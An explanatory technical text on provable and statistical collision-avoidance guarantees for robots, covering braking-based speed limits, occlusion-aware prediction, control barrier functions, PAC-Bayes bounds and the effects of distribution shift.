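With a braking rate of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a robot that can see 3 metres ahead may drive at up to 2.26 m/s. At a blind corner where it can see only 0.5 metres of its path, it must slow down to 0.82 m/s. The Turtlebot can't exceed 0.22 m/s, so a clear view of 7 cm is enough for it to stop in time.

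The speed limit grows roughly with the square root of the viewing distance, so a sensor that sees 6 metres instead of 3 raises it by only 45 per cent, to 3.27 m/s. With a 3-metre view, reacting instantly would raise the limit to 2.45 m/s, while a floor slippery enough to halve the braking rate would lower it to 1.63 m/s.

### Free space expires when obstacles can move

In a building with people, a patch of floor that was empty a minute ago may be occupied now. If hidden people can walk at up to $V_o$, they can enter the free space anywhere it borders unseen floor. After $\tau$ seconds, the robot can count on only places more than $V_o\tau$ from that border to still be free.

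For example, a scanner might show that a circle with a radius of 3 metres and an area of 28 m² is empty. If someone just outside can walk at 1 m/s, only the inner 13 m² are sure to be empty one second later, and only 3 m² after two seconds. After three seconds, no part of the circle is sure to be empty unless the robot has scanned again. A solid wall along part of the edge would make the safe area shrink more slowly, because nobody can walk through it.

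The speed limit becomes stricter too, because the viewing distance now has to cover the passive safety margin for a robot at constant speed:

$$\varepsilon v + \frac{v^2}{2b} + V_o\left(\varepsilon + \frac{v}{b}\right) \le R.$$

The table uses the same brakes and reaction time as before.

| Viewing distance | Top speed if nothing moves | Top speed if hidden people walk at up to 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
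| 0.5 m | 0.82 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.23 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.26 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.97 m/s | 2.12 m/s |

The argument that the safe set can only grow also fails here, because free space can now disappear between updates. A robot can instead approve only plans that end with a stop and stay clear, along the whole path, of anywhere a person or another vehicle could be when the robot gets there. If the next plan fails this check, the robot carries out the rest of the previous one. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, tested this method on a self-driving BMW in a car park. The car drove at 2 m/s and checked plans covering 1.6 seconds. When a pedestrian blocked its way, no new plan passed the check, so the car completed the braking manoeuvre in the last approved plan and stopped in front of the pedestrian.

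### Hidden cars, cyclists and pedestrians

On a road, it would be far too cautious to assume that something could come from every point at the edge of the view in any direction. Koschi and Althoff assume that hidden road users largely follow the traffic rules. They represent them by *phantoms*, imaginary road users that their program places at the edge of the field of view:

1. The program finds every place where a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge of the view.
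2. It ignores the places from which nobody could get in the car's way, such as a lane that leads away from the car's route.
3. At each remaining place it adds a phantom. A phantom pedestrian may have any speed up to 2 m/s and any heading. A phantom vehicle faces along its lane and may have any speed up to 1.2 times the speed limit.
4. In the car's own lane ahead, the phantom is a stationary obstacle, because a vehicle that has already stopped is the worst case there.
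5. The program calculates everywhere the phantoms could go, just as it does for detected road users, and the car must avoid all of these areas.

At a simulated city intersection with a sensor range of 33 metres, this produced three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

Koschi and Althoff call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the automated car doesn't cause an accident. It doesn't cover a hidden driver who approaches at 80 km/h where the limit is 50, because the phantom vehicle assumed there drives at no more than 60 km/h.

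The program also ran in a test car on public roads near Munich. Over four drives, it predicted the motion of 211,863 phantoms in 29,818 planning steps, or about seven per step. A prediction 2 seconds ahead took 9.86 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds, so some predictions must have taken much longer.

These drives show that the method is fast enough on average to run in a car, but they provide little evidence about its safety. A human drove because the team didn't have permission to let the car drive itself, and the team planned the automated car's paths afterwards from the recordings. The program also assumed a rectangular field of view with no hidden areas inside it. The phantoms therefore represented traffic beyond the sensors' range, but not people or vehicles hidden within that range, such as a child behind a parked van.

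Pedestrians exceeded the assumed maximum speed of 2 m/s in 5.8 per cent of the 15,650 recorded cases. Across all road users, measurement errors and gaps in the map caused most violations of the assumptions, but some people actually broke the assumed rules. If a visible pedestrian is too fast, the program raises the speed limit it assumes for that person, but it can't do this for someone it hasn't seen.

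### Using earlier observations to rule out hidden traffic

If a phantom vehicle can have any speed up to the limit, it often represents cars that couldn't be there. Suppose a parked lorry hides a stretch of road in which a car has only 6 metres to move. The robot has watched both ends for two seconds and seen nothing enter or leave. A car driving at 16.7 m/s, which is 1.2 times a limit of 50 km/h, would have crossed those 6 metres in 0.4 seconds. If a hidden car can't accelerate faster than 8 m/s², its speed is at most 9.8 m/s, because it must have started from a standstill within the hidden stretch.

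The method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) prevented all collisions at three simulated intersections without tracking possible hidden vehicles over time, but the paper suggests such tracking to reduce the uncertainty about them. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* implements this idea. As the vehicle moves forward, its program carries the possible hidden road users from one observation to the next and removes those that the new observation rules out. The vehicle can then drive less cautiously and still keep its safety guarantee under stated assumptions.

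*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (September 2026) presents a method that keeps a possible hidden vehicle as a candidate only if it finds a past trajectory for it. That trajectory must fit the map, the vehicle's physical limits and all the sensor data from several frames.

### Reaching the goal without getting trapped

A robot that never enters unseen space may never reach its goal. The Turtlebot can usually solve this by stopping and turning on the spot to look around. If it finds a dead end, it can drive back the way it came.

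Some vehicles can't do that. Suppose a small aircraft flies at a constant 1 m/s and can turn by at most 1 radian per second, so its tightest circle is 2 metres across. In an alley 1.5 metres wide it has no room to turn around, and if the alley is a dead end, it will crash. It could stay safe by circling in an open area forever, but then it would never reach its goal.

Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018), in *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*, let such a vehicle explore only where it can get back. From every state on a planned path, the vehicle must be able to return to its starting state or reach the goal without leaving the known free space. Their program works as follows:

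1. It picks random states in the free space and looks for a safe path to each one from a state it can already reach.
2. For each state it can reach, it looks for a safe path back to the start or on to the goal. If it finds one, it marks the state as viable.
3. It sends the vehicle to a viable state that it hasn't visited yet, usually the one nearest the goal, and plans the way back before the vehicle sets off.
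4. The sensors discover more free space along the way, which makes more states viable. Once the goal is among them, the vehicle goes there.

The aircraft therefore stays out of the alley until it can see a way through to the goal or enough room to turn around at the other end.

The safety argument again uses the fact that known free space only grows in a static scene. If the program finds no better plan, the vehicle can keep following its old one, which ends in a loop it can safely repeat. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also prove that if the goal can be reached by exploring in this way, the vehicle will find it with probability 1, given unlimited time. The theorem does not cover cases where the only route to the goal is one the vehicle is never allowed to try, which can happen if a bend in the alley hides its exit.

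The method was tested in one simulated environment, with a quadrotor that followed plans made for a simpler, car-like vehicle. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation done in advance bounded how far the quadrotor could stray from such a plan, and the planner kept that much extra space clear. The obstacles were stationary and the sensor made no errors, so the test did not cover changes that could happen in a real building, such as someone closing a door on the route home.

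### Learning the safety function

Even the local update took about a second for a car with three state variables, and grid calculations become impractical beyond about five or six variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) moves the slow computation to before the drive. A program solves the Hamilton-Jacobi problem for many example scenes, and a neural network learns to estimate the value function from what the robot can observe locally. During the drive, the robot only has to run the network.

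Two of the five methods in this dissertation are for stationary surroundings. In both, one network converts a map of distances to nearby obstacles into the weights of a second, smaller network, which estimates the value of the robot's state. The robot can run the smaller network many times for each new map. In simulations and tests with ground and aerial robots, the learned functions prevented collisions better than methods based on distance or on hand-designed safety functions. One method replaces the grid calculation with a search through sequences of extreme commands, such as full braking and the sharpest possible turn. It produced safety functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

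The exact value function comes with a proof, and a learned estimate of it doesn't. Even a small error near $V = 0$ can make an unsafe state look safe. Most of Derajić's methods prevent one kind of mistake by calculating the estimate as

$$\hat{V}(x) = l(x) - \hat{r}(x), \qquad \hat{r}(x) \ge 0.$$

The distance $l$ comes directly from the map, and the network learns only the correction $\hat{r}$, which accounts for things like braking distance. Since the correction can't be negative, $\hat{V}$ is never greater than $l$, so the network can't classify a state inside a mapped obstacle as safe, however badly it performs.

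The network can still underestimate the correction. The earlier robot is 0.9 metres from a wide box and needs 1.125 metres to stop, so the correct value is $0.9 - 1.125 = -0.225$ and a collision is inevitable. If the network estimates the correction as 0.8 instead of 1.125, the result is $+0.1$ and the state counts as safe.

Unseen obstacles need a separate assumption. Bajcsy and colleagues treat unseen space as an obstacle, so the robot keeps away from it. Derajić instead assumes that the robot can still avoid any new obstacle when the sensors reveal it. Whether it can depends on the sensors' range, the building's corners and the robot's speed, so an engineer would have to ensure this separately, for example with the speed limits calculated above.

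Even then, a new observation can put the robot outside its updated safe set. For example, the robot might have to turn right to avoid a newly revealed box and left to avoid a wall already on the map, so that no command avoids both. Derajić therefore says the program has to check the robot's state against the new set at every update, or keep an extra margin.

In a static scene, safety can again be proved if the robot uses the learned function only as a guide and also checks that a complete stopping path stays within the known free space, as Hobbs and colleagues do for a backup controller. If the robot had made this check at every control period, it would have stopped in front of the wide box, whatever value the network had estimated.

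## Guarantees that cover many obstacle layouts at once

Most of the checks described so far begin when the robot detects an obstacle, but an engineer can also check the controller before anyone knows where the obstacles will be. One way is to describe an obstacle by its size and position relative to the robot, then prove that the robot is safe for every size and position in a stated range. Another is to test the robot in many random layouts and use the results to calculate how often it could collide in new ones.

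### Describing an obstacle relative to the robot

A full description of the Turtlebot and one round obstacle takes six numbers: the robot's $x$, $y$ and $\theta$, the two coordinates of the obstacle's centre, and its radius. Only three numbers matter for a collision, namely the distance $\rho$ between the two centres, the angle $\varphi$ from the robot's heading to the obstacle, and the obstacle's radius $r$. If the robot drives at speed $v$ and turns at the rate $\omega$, these change as follows:

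$$\dot\rho = -v\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot\varphi = \frac{v}{\rho}\sin\varphi - \omega, \qquad \dot r = 0.$$

The robot's position in the room doesn't appear in these equations. A proof for every distance from 0.5 to 4 metres, every angle and every obstacle radius from 10 to 50 cm would therefore apply in any room, whether the obstacle is a bin or a barrel.

The commands $v$ and $\omega$ must not depend on the position in the room either. The Turtlebot's network doesn't meet this requirement, because it computes them from $x$, $y$ and $\theta$. An engineer can instead leave the network out of the proof and show that a safe command always exists. A small program then corrects the network's command during the drive whenever it isn't safe.

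### Control barrier functions

The barrier functions in the first section belong to a robot whose controller is already fixed. A *control barrier function* $h$ is for a robot that can still choose its command. Its sign is the other way round, so $h$ is negative in every unsafe state and the robot has to keep it at zero or above. Near the boundary $h = 0$, at least one permitted command $u$ must satisfy

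$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The smaller $h$ is, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot always obeys this condition, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$ and never becomes negative.

The Turtlebot's model lets it change speed instantly, so $h$ can be the distance to the unsafe region straight ahead. Then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le \gamma h$. With $\gamma = 0.6$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.18 m/s when it is 30 cm away and up to 0.06 m/s when it is 10 cm away.

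Distance alone doesn't work for a robot that needs time to brake. Its command is an acceleration $a$, which has no immediate effect on $\dot h = -v$, so a fast robot close to the obstacle has no command that satisfies the condition. Subtracting the braking distance solves this:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v\,a}{b}.$$

Full braking means $a = -b$, which gives $\dot h = 0$, so the robot always has a permitted command while $h$ is not negative. Suppose it drives at 1 m/s towards a box 1 metre away and can brake at 1 m/s². Then $h$ is 0.5 m. With $\gamma = 0.6$ the robot must brake at 0.7 m/s² or more, while with $\gamma = 2$ it may keep its speed for now.

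A safety filter like those Hobbs and colleagues describe can enforce this condition during a drive. For many robots the condition is linear in the command, so a computer can quickly find the closest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem.

### One barrier for every obstacle

A drone has to tilt before it can slow down, so its ability to stop depends on its tilt and rotation as well as its speed. A good barrier for such a vehicle is hard to write by hand. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) trains a network to serve as the barrier for a single spherical obstacle, using only relative coordinates. On a new map, the filter evaluates this network once for each sphere and requires a command that satisfies all the resulting conditions.

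This works only if the relative coordinates contain everything that affects how they change, a property called *closure*. For example, a simple aircraft moving in a vertical plane has a propeller that pushes only along its own axis, while gravity pulls it down. If it approaches an obstacle from below, it can brake only by reducing thrust and letting gravity slow it, but from above it can use its thrust to brake. A barrier that receives the obstacle's distance but not its direction can't distinguish these cases.

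Bhave and Khound trained one barrier with the direction and one without, then started the aircraft at speed below an obstacle. In 65 of these starts, braking alone could have prevented a collision. The aircraft still collided in 16 of those 65 with the barrier that lacked the direction, and in 5 with the other. When the aircraft started above the obstacle, where braking is easier, the two barriers performed about equally well.

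A verifier can still use incomplete coordinates if it allows for every possible value of what is missing. If $z$ stands for the relative coordinates, $\xi$ for the missing information and $F$ for the equations of motion, the barrier $h_1$ must satisfy

$$\min_{\xi}\ \max_{u}\ \nabla h_1(z)\cdot F(z,u,\xi) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h_1(z).$$

The paper proves that if this holds throughout a range of $z$, and $h_1$ is negative wherever the vehicle is too close, the barrier is valid for every obstacle in every map while $z$ stays in that range. This guarantee makes the controller more cautious. Without the direction, the aircraft would have to assume the weak braking from below even when it is above the obstacle.

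For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the paper avoids this loss by expressing the obstacle's position, the velocity and the direction of gravity in coordinates fixed to the drone's body. These coordinates contain all the information needed for the equations.

### How much of the range the check covers

The quadrotor's check covers these values:

- spheres with a radius of 0.6 to 1.4 metres;
- positions up to 5 metres away along each horizontal axis and up to 3 metres above or below;
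- speeds of up to 2 m/s along each axis;
- roll and pitch of up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees);
- rotation rates of up to 1.5 radians per second.

Bhave and Khound tested the condition on randomly drawn states but did not prove it for every combination of these values. It held in 99.98 per cent of the states near the barrier's boundary, and in 99.1 per cent when the drone wasn't rotating.

The check was stricter for two simpler vehicles, the planar aircraft and a point that can accelerate in any direction on a plane. For these, a program drew 2,500 small boxes of relative coordinates at random and tried to prove the condition for every state inside each box. Among the boxes where the condition mattered, it succeeded for 97.2 per cent of the aircraft's and 99.6 per cent of the point's. The boxes had to be tiny, because with sides of 0.1 the program could prove the condition in only 35.1 per cent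 of the point's boxes, compared with 99.6 per cent with sides of 0.00125. Filling the whole range with boxes that small would take at least hundreds of billions of them, even though the point has only four relative coordinates.

The paper describes the result as a statistical estimate, not a proof over the whole range. The theorem about all maps is sound, but nobody has yet shown that the trained barriers fully meet its conditions.

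### Results on new maps

Bhave and Khound used 24 maps while developing the controller and kept another 24 for the final test. Each map contained one to four stationary spheres, and each vehicle started from rest at 12 places per map, for 288 runs per set. Before the vehicle carried out a command, a program simulated one 0.05-second time step to make sure the barrier stayed positive. A second version for the quadrotor also simulated 26 steps of braking afterwards.

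| Vehicle | Collisions, development maps | Reached the goal | Collisions, held-out maps | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a plane | 0 of 288 | 96.9% | 0 of 288 | 97.9% |
| Planar aircraft | 0 of 288 | 97.2% | 0 of 288 | 97.6% |
| Quadrotor, one-step check | 0 of 288 | 99.3% | 0 of 288 | 99.0% |
| Quadrotor, braking check | 0 of 288 | 99.7% | 0 of 288 | 97.2% |

The barrier is only part of the reason there were no collisions. Without the simulated check, the quadrotor collided in 5 of 576 runs. With the check but no barrier, it collided in 23 of 288 held-out runs, or 10 with the braking version of the check. With a hand-designed barrier and the braking check, it also avoided every collision and reached the goal in 99.3 per cent of held-out runs.

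The learned barrier did better than the hand-designed one when the quadrotor started close to an obstacle and was already flying towards it. It was positive for 48 of 288 such starts, compared with 27 for the hand-designed barrier, and none of those 48 led to a collision. But braking could have prevented a collision in 103 of the starts, so the learned barrier treated more than half of the recoverable starts as unsafe.

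### Several obstacles close together

A proof for one obstacle shows that the robot can avoid that obstacle. If there are two obstacles, the robot needs a single command that avoids both, and such a command may not exist.

Suppose a vehicle 50 cm wide that cannot stop is flying towards two pillars with a 40 cm gap between them. One proof shows that it could avoid the left pillar alone by passing on the right, and another shows that it could avoid the right pillar alone by passing on the left. Both proofs are correct, but each relies on an escape route that the other pillar blocks. The vehicle could perhaps still fly around the pair, but neither proof shows that.

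Braking avoids this problem when the obstacles stand still, because the same command works for all of them, so the rule by Mitsch and colleagues covers any number of obstacles. For vehicles that have to steer, Bhave and Khound assume that a common command exists. This was almost always true on their maps. Across 1,152 quadrotor runs, the conditions for the different spheres contradicted each other at only one time step. They also tried 288 runs among 6 to 10 obstacles with narrow gaps. The quadrotor collided once with the one-step check. With the braking check it never collided, but it reached the goal less often than with the hand-designed barrier.

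An engineer could verify the controller against two obstacles together, but two is the practical limit for a grid calculation because each round obstacle on a flat floor adds three relative coordinates.

### Testing on random layouts

Sampling handles crowded layouts easily because each test includes the whole scene. A program generates random layouts, runs the robot once in each, and counts the collisions.

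Suppose the robot collides in a fraction $p$ of all layouts that the program could generate. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent layouts without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no collisions in 1,000 layouts, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no collisions would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. A single collision in 1,000 layouts raises the bound to 0.47 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million layouts without a collision.

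The formula requires the layouts to be independent. Bhave and Khound report its bound of about 1 per cent for 288 runs without a collision, but they note that starts on the same map share its obstacles. Their held-out runs used only 24 different maps. For the share of new maps on which at least one of 12 starts leads to a collision, $n$ is 24 and the bound is 12 per cent.

The engineer must also finish the controller before the test. If the robot fails in three layouts and someone retrains the controller until it passes them, the same 1,000 layouts no longer give a valid bound. The engineer then needs either new layouts or a formula that accounts for the retraining.

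### Bounds from the training layouts

PAC-Bayes theory provides such a formula ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies it to robots in new surroundings. Before seeing any layouts, the engineer assigns a probability to each controller in a set of possible controllers. This distribution is the *prior* $P_0$. Training then shifts probability towards the controllers that do well, producing a new distribution $P$. For each drive, the robot picks a controller at random from $P$.

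With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training layouts, the true collision rate $C$ satisfies

$$C \le C_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/P_{0,i})$, measures how far training has moved the probabilities. With 50 controllers of equal prior probability, the divergence is $\ln 50 = 3.9$ if training puts all the probability on one of them, and $\ln 5 = 1.6$ if it spreads the probability evenly over the best ten. For a single chosen controller and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on the collision rate is 8 percentage points above the training rate with 1,000 layouts and 24 points above it with 100.

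Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that drives at a constant 2.5 m/s and can only steer. Its sensor measures distances along 20 rays in front of it, and the controller turns away from nearby obstacles. The 50 controllers differ in how much weight they give to each ray. Every room was 10 metres square and contained 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, and the vehicle had to drive for 5 seconds without a collision. To find the true rate, the team ran the trained controllers in 100,000 more rooms. The bounds in the table come from a sharper version of the formula and hold with 99 per cent probability.

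| Training rooms | Upper bound on collisions | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Using more rooms tightened the bound but didn't make the vehicle safer. It still hit something in about one room in twelve, because none of the 50 controllers could brake. A test in 1,000 new rooms with the same collision rate would give a bound of about 11 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound of 12.1 per cent is nearly as tight and needs no extra rooms, which matters when the layouts come from real buildings rather than a program.

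The controllers in this test were simple formulas with adjustable weights. The paper used a neural network only for a robot arm that picks up objects. After training on 2,000 objects, the bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6 per cent, and the arm succeeded with 82 per cent of 1,000 new objects.

The team also flew a small drone among large cylinders in a netted area. The bound from 1,000 simulated layouts guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6 per cent, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. With so few flights, that result is compatible with any true rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system measured the positions of the drone and cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have detected.

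### Training until the test passes

*Statistical model checking* tests a system on random scenarios until the results support a stated probability bound. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, make this test part of the training:

1. The program trains a network on a small set of scenarios. It makes random changes to the weights, simulates each changed network, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. This is called an evolution strategy.
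2. It tests the trained network on new random scenarios.
3. If the network fails in some of them, the program adds those scenarios to the training set and returns to step 1.
4. If the network passes, the program enlarges the region of permitted starting states and trains again. It stops when it can't enlarge the region in any direction.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which adopts the same procedure, gives one reason for using an evolution strategy. The strategy scores whole drives, so it also works for controllers that make decisions very often. Reinforcement learning has trouble with such controllers because successive states are almost identical.

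The method guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, that the final network breaks a safety limit or performs worse than promised in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues tried it on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor. The regions that passed were 6 times as large for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor as those for which a conventional controller had a mathematical guarantee. The quadrotor's ratio is so large because its region has 12 dimensions. On average, both regions were about 57 per cent wider per dimension than the conventional controller's.

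Four networks trained by ordinary or safety-oriented reinforcement learning all failed the same test. In the enlarged regions, they broke a limit in 7 to 20 per cent of scenarios with the cart and 15 to 54 per cent with the quadrotor. On real hardware, the new networks also flew the quadrotor through a series of waypoints while a powerful fan blew at it, which the conventional controller failed to do.

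These scenarios varied the starting state and the disturbances but contained no obstacles. The statistical theorem holds for any kind of random scenario, so an engineer could include a random obstacle layout in each one. But the experiments don't show whether the training would still succeed with obstacles.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad network will pass. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of passing a bad network, and ten bad networks are tested one after another, the chance that one of them passes is almost 10 per cent. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which describes the earlier version of the method, also allows a 1 per cent chance of this error in every round. In practice this probably does little harm, because a network had to pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row, and one that fails in 1 per cent of scenarios has only a 0.004 per cent chance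 of doing so.

They also tested 25 published networks for simulated walking robots, checking only whether the robot stayed in a safe posture. Only 6 passed. Training rewards a high average score, so a network can do well by that measure and still fail too often to meet a 1 per cent bound.

### When the layouts change

All these bounds assume that the layouts used in testing and those the robot meets in use come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail, for example if a warehouse later adds narrow aisles or a customer has more furniture than the engineer expected.

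Let $D$ be the distribution of layouts in the test and $D'$ the one in use. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set $B$ of layouts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D') = \max_{B}\,\big|D'(B) - D(B)\big|.$$

Now let $A$ be the set of layouts in which the robot collides. Its old collision probability is $p = D(A)$ and the new one is $p' = D'(A)$. Since $A$ is one of the sets that the definition covers,

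$$p' = D(A) + \big(D'(A) - D(A)\big) \le p + \mathrm{TV}(D, D').$$

Suppose the robot passed 1,000 random layouts without a collision, so $p$ is at most 0.3 per cent. The customer's warehouse has the same three kinds of layout but in different proportions:

| Kind of layout | Share in the test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 70% | 60% |
| Scattered boxes | 25% | 25% |
| Narrow aisles | 5% | 15% |

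The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, $\tfrac12(10 + 0 + 10) = 10$ per cent. The new bound is therefore 10.3 per cent, more than thirty times the old one.

The bound is so high because it allows for a collision in every additional narrow aisle. But the robot didn't collide in the narrow aisles included in the test. If the layouts of each kind are otherwise similar to those in the test, no layout is more than three times as likely as before, since $15/5 = 3$. The collision probability can then at most triple, to 0.9 per cent.

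This better bound isn't available for an obstacle the test never included. If 10 per cent of the layouts in use contain a glass table and none of the test layouts did, the robot might collide every time it meets one. The bound is again 10.3 per cent, and further analysis of the old test can't lower it.

Majumdar and colleagues derive a similar bound that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $D'$ and $D$. In their experiment, all the cylinders in a room had the same radius, and the average radius was 49 cm in training but 60 cm in use, which gave a divergence of 0.082. With 1,000 training rooms, the bound on the collision rate was 23.8 per cent, and the vehicle collided in about 8 per cent of the new rooms. Adding the total variation distance instead would have given a weaker bound, about 29 per cent for a controller trained in the usual way, because a divergence of 0.082 allows a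 distance of up to 20 per cent.

The team could calculate the divergence because it had chosen both distributions. An engineer who sells a robot rarely knows the distribution of layouts in customers' buildings. Neither formula gives a bound without a limit on how much that distribution differs from the one used in the test.

### One particular room, or a new kind of obstacle

Before a robot starts work in a particular office, an engineer can measure the furniture and check that it is within the range of relative positions and sizes for which a complete proof exists. If it is, the proof applies to that office, however uncommon such offices are, provided that the robot always has a command that avoids every obstacle at once.

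A sampled bound of 0.3 per cent applies to offices as a group. Like the percentages from calibrating an obstacle detector, it doesn't show whether a particular office is one of the bad ones. An engineer who already knows the layout can simulate that office, but that is a separate test.

The approaches also differ in how they handle objects that nobody considered in advance. A proof about spheres covers any stationary object that fits inside a permitted sphere, whether it is a box, a plant or a sculpture. A cardboard box with 40 cm sides fits inside a sphere with a radius of 60 cm, the smallest in the quadrotor's range. A wall panel 4 metres long would need a radius of at least 2 metres, which is outside the range. Several smaller spheres could cover the panel, but then the drone again needs one command that avoids them all. A sampled test can't be extended to an unfamiliar object in this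 way, so the engineer can only estimate the share of layouts that will contain the object and add it to the collision bound.

The neural barriers so far have the limits of both approaches. Their theorem covers every map within the range, but random samples are the only evidence that the barrier satisfies the theorem's condition. Those samples were spread evenly over the whole range, while a drone in use may spend much of its time in a small part of it. If most of the 0.02 per cent of states where the condition fails are in that part, the drone will encounter them far more often than 0.02 per cent of the time.
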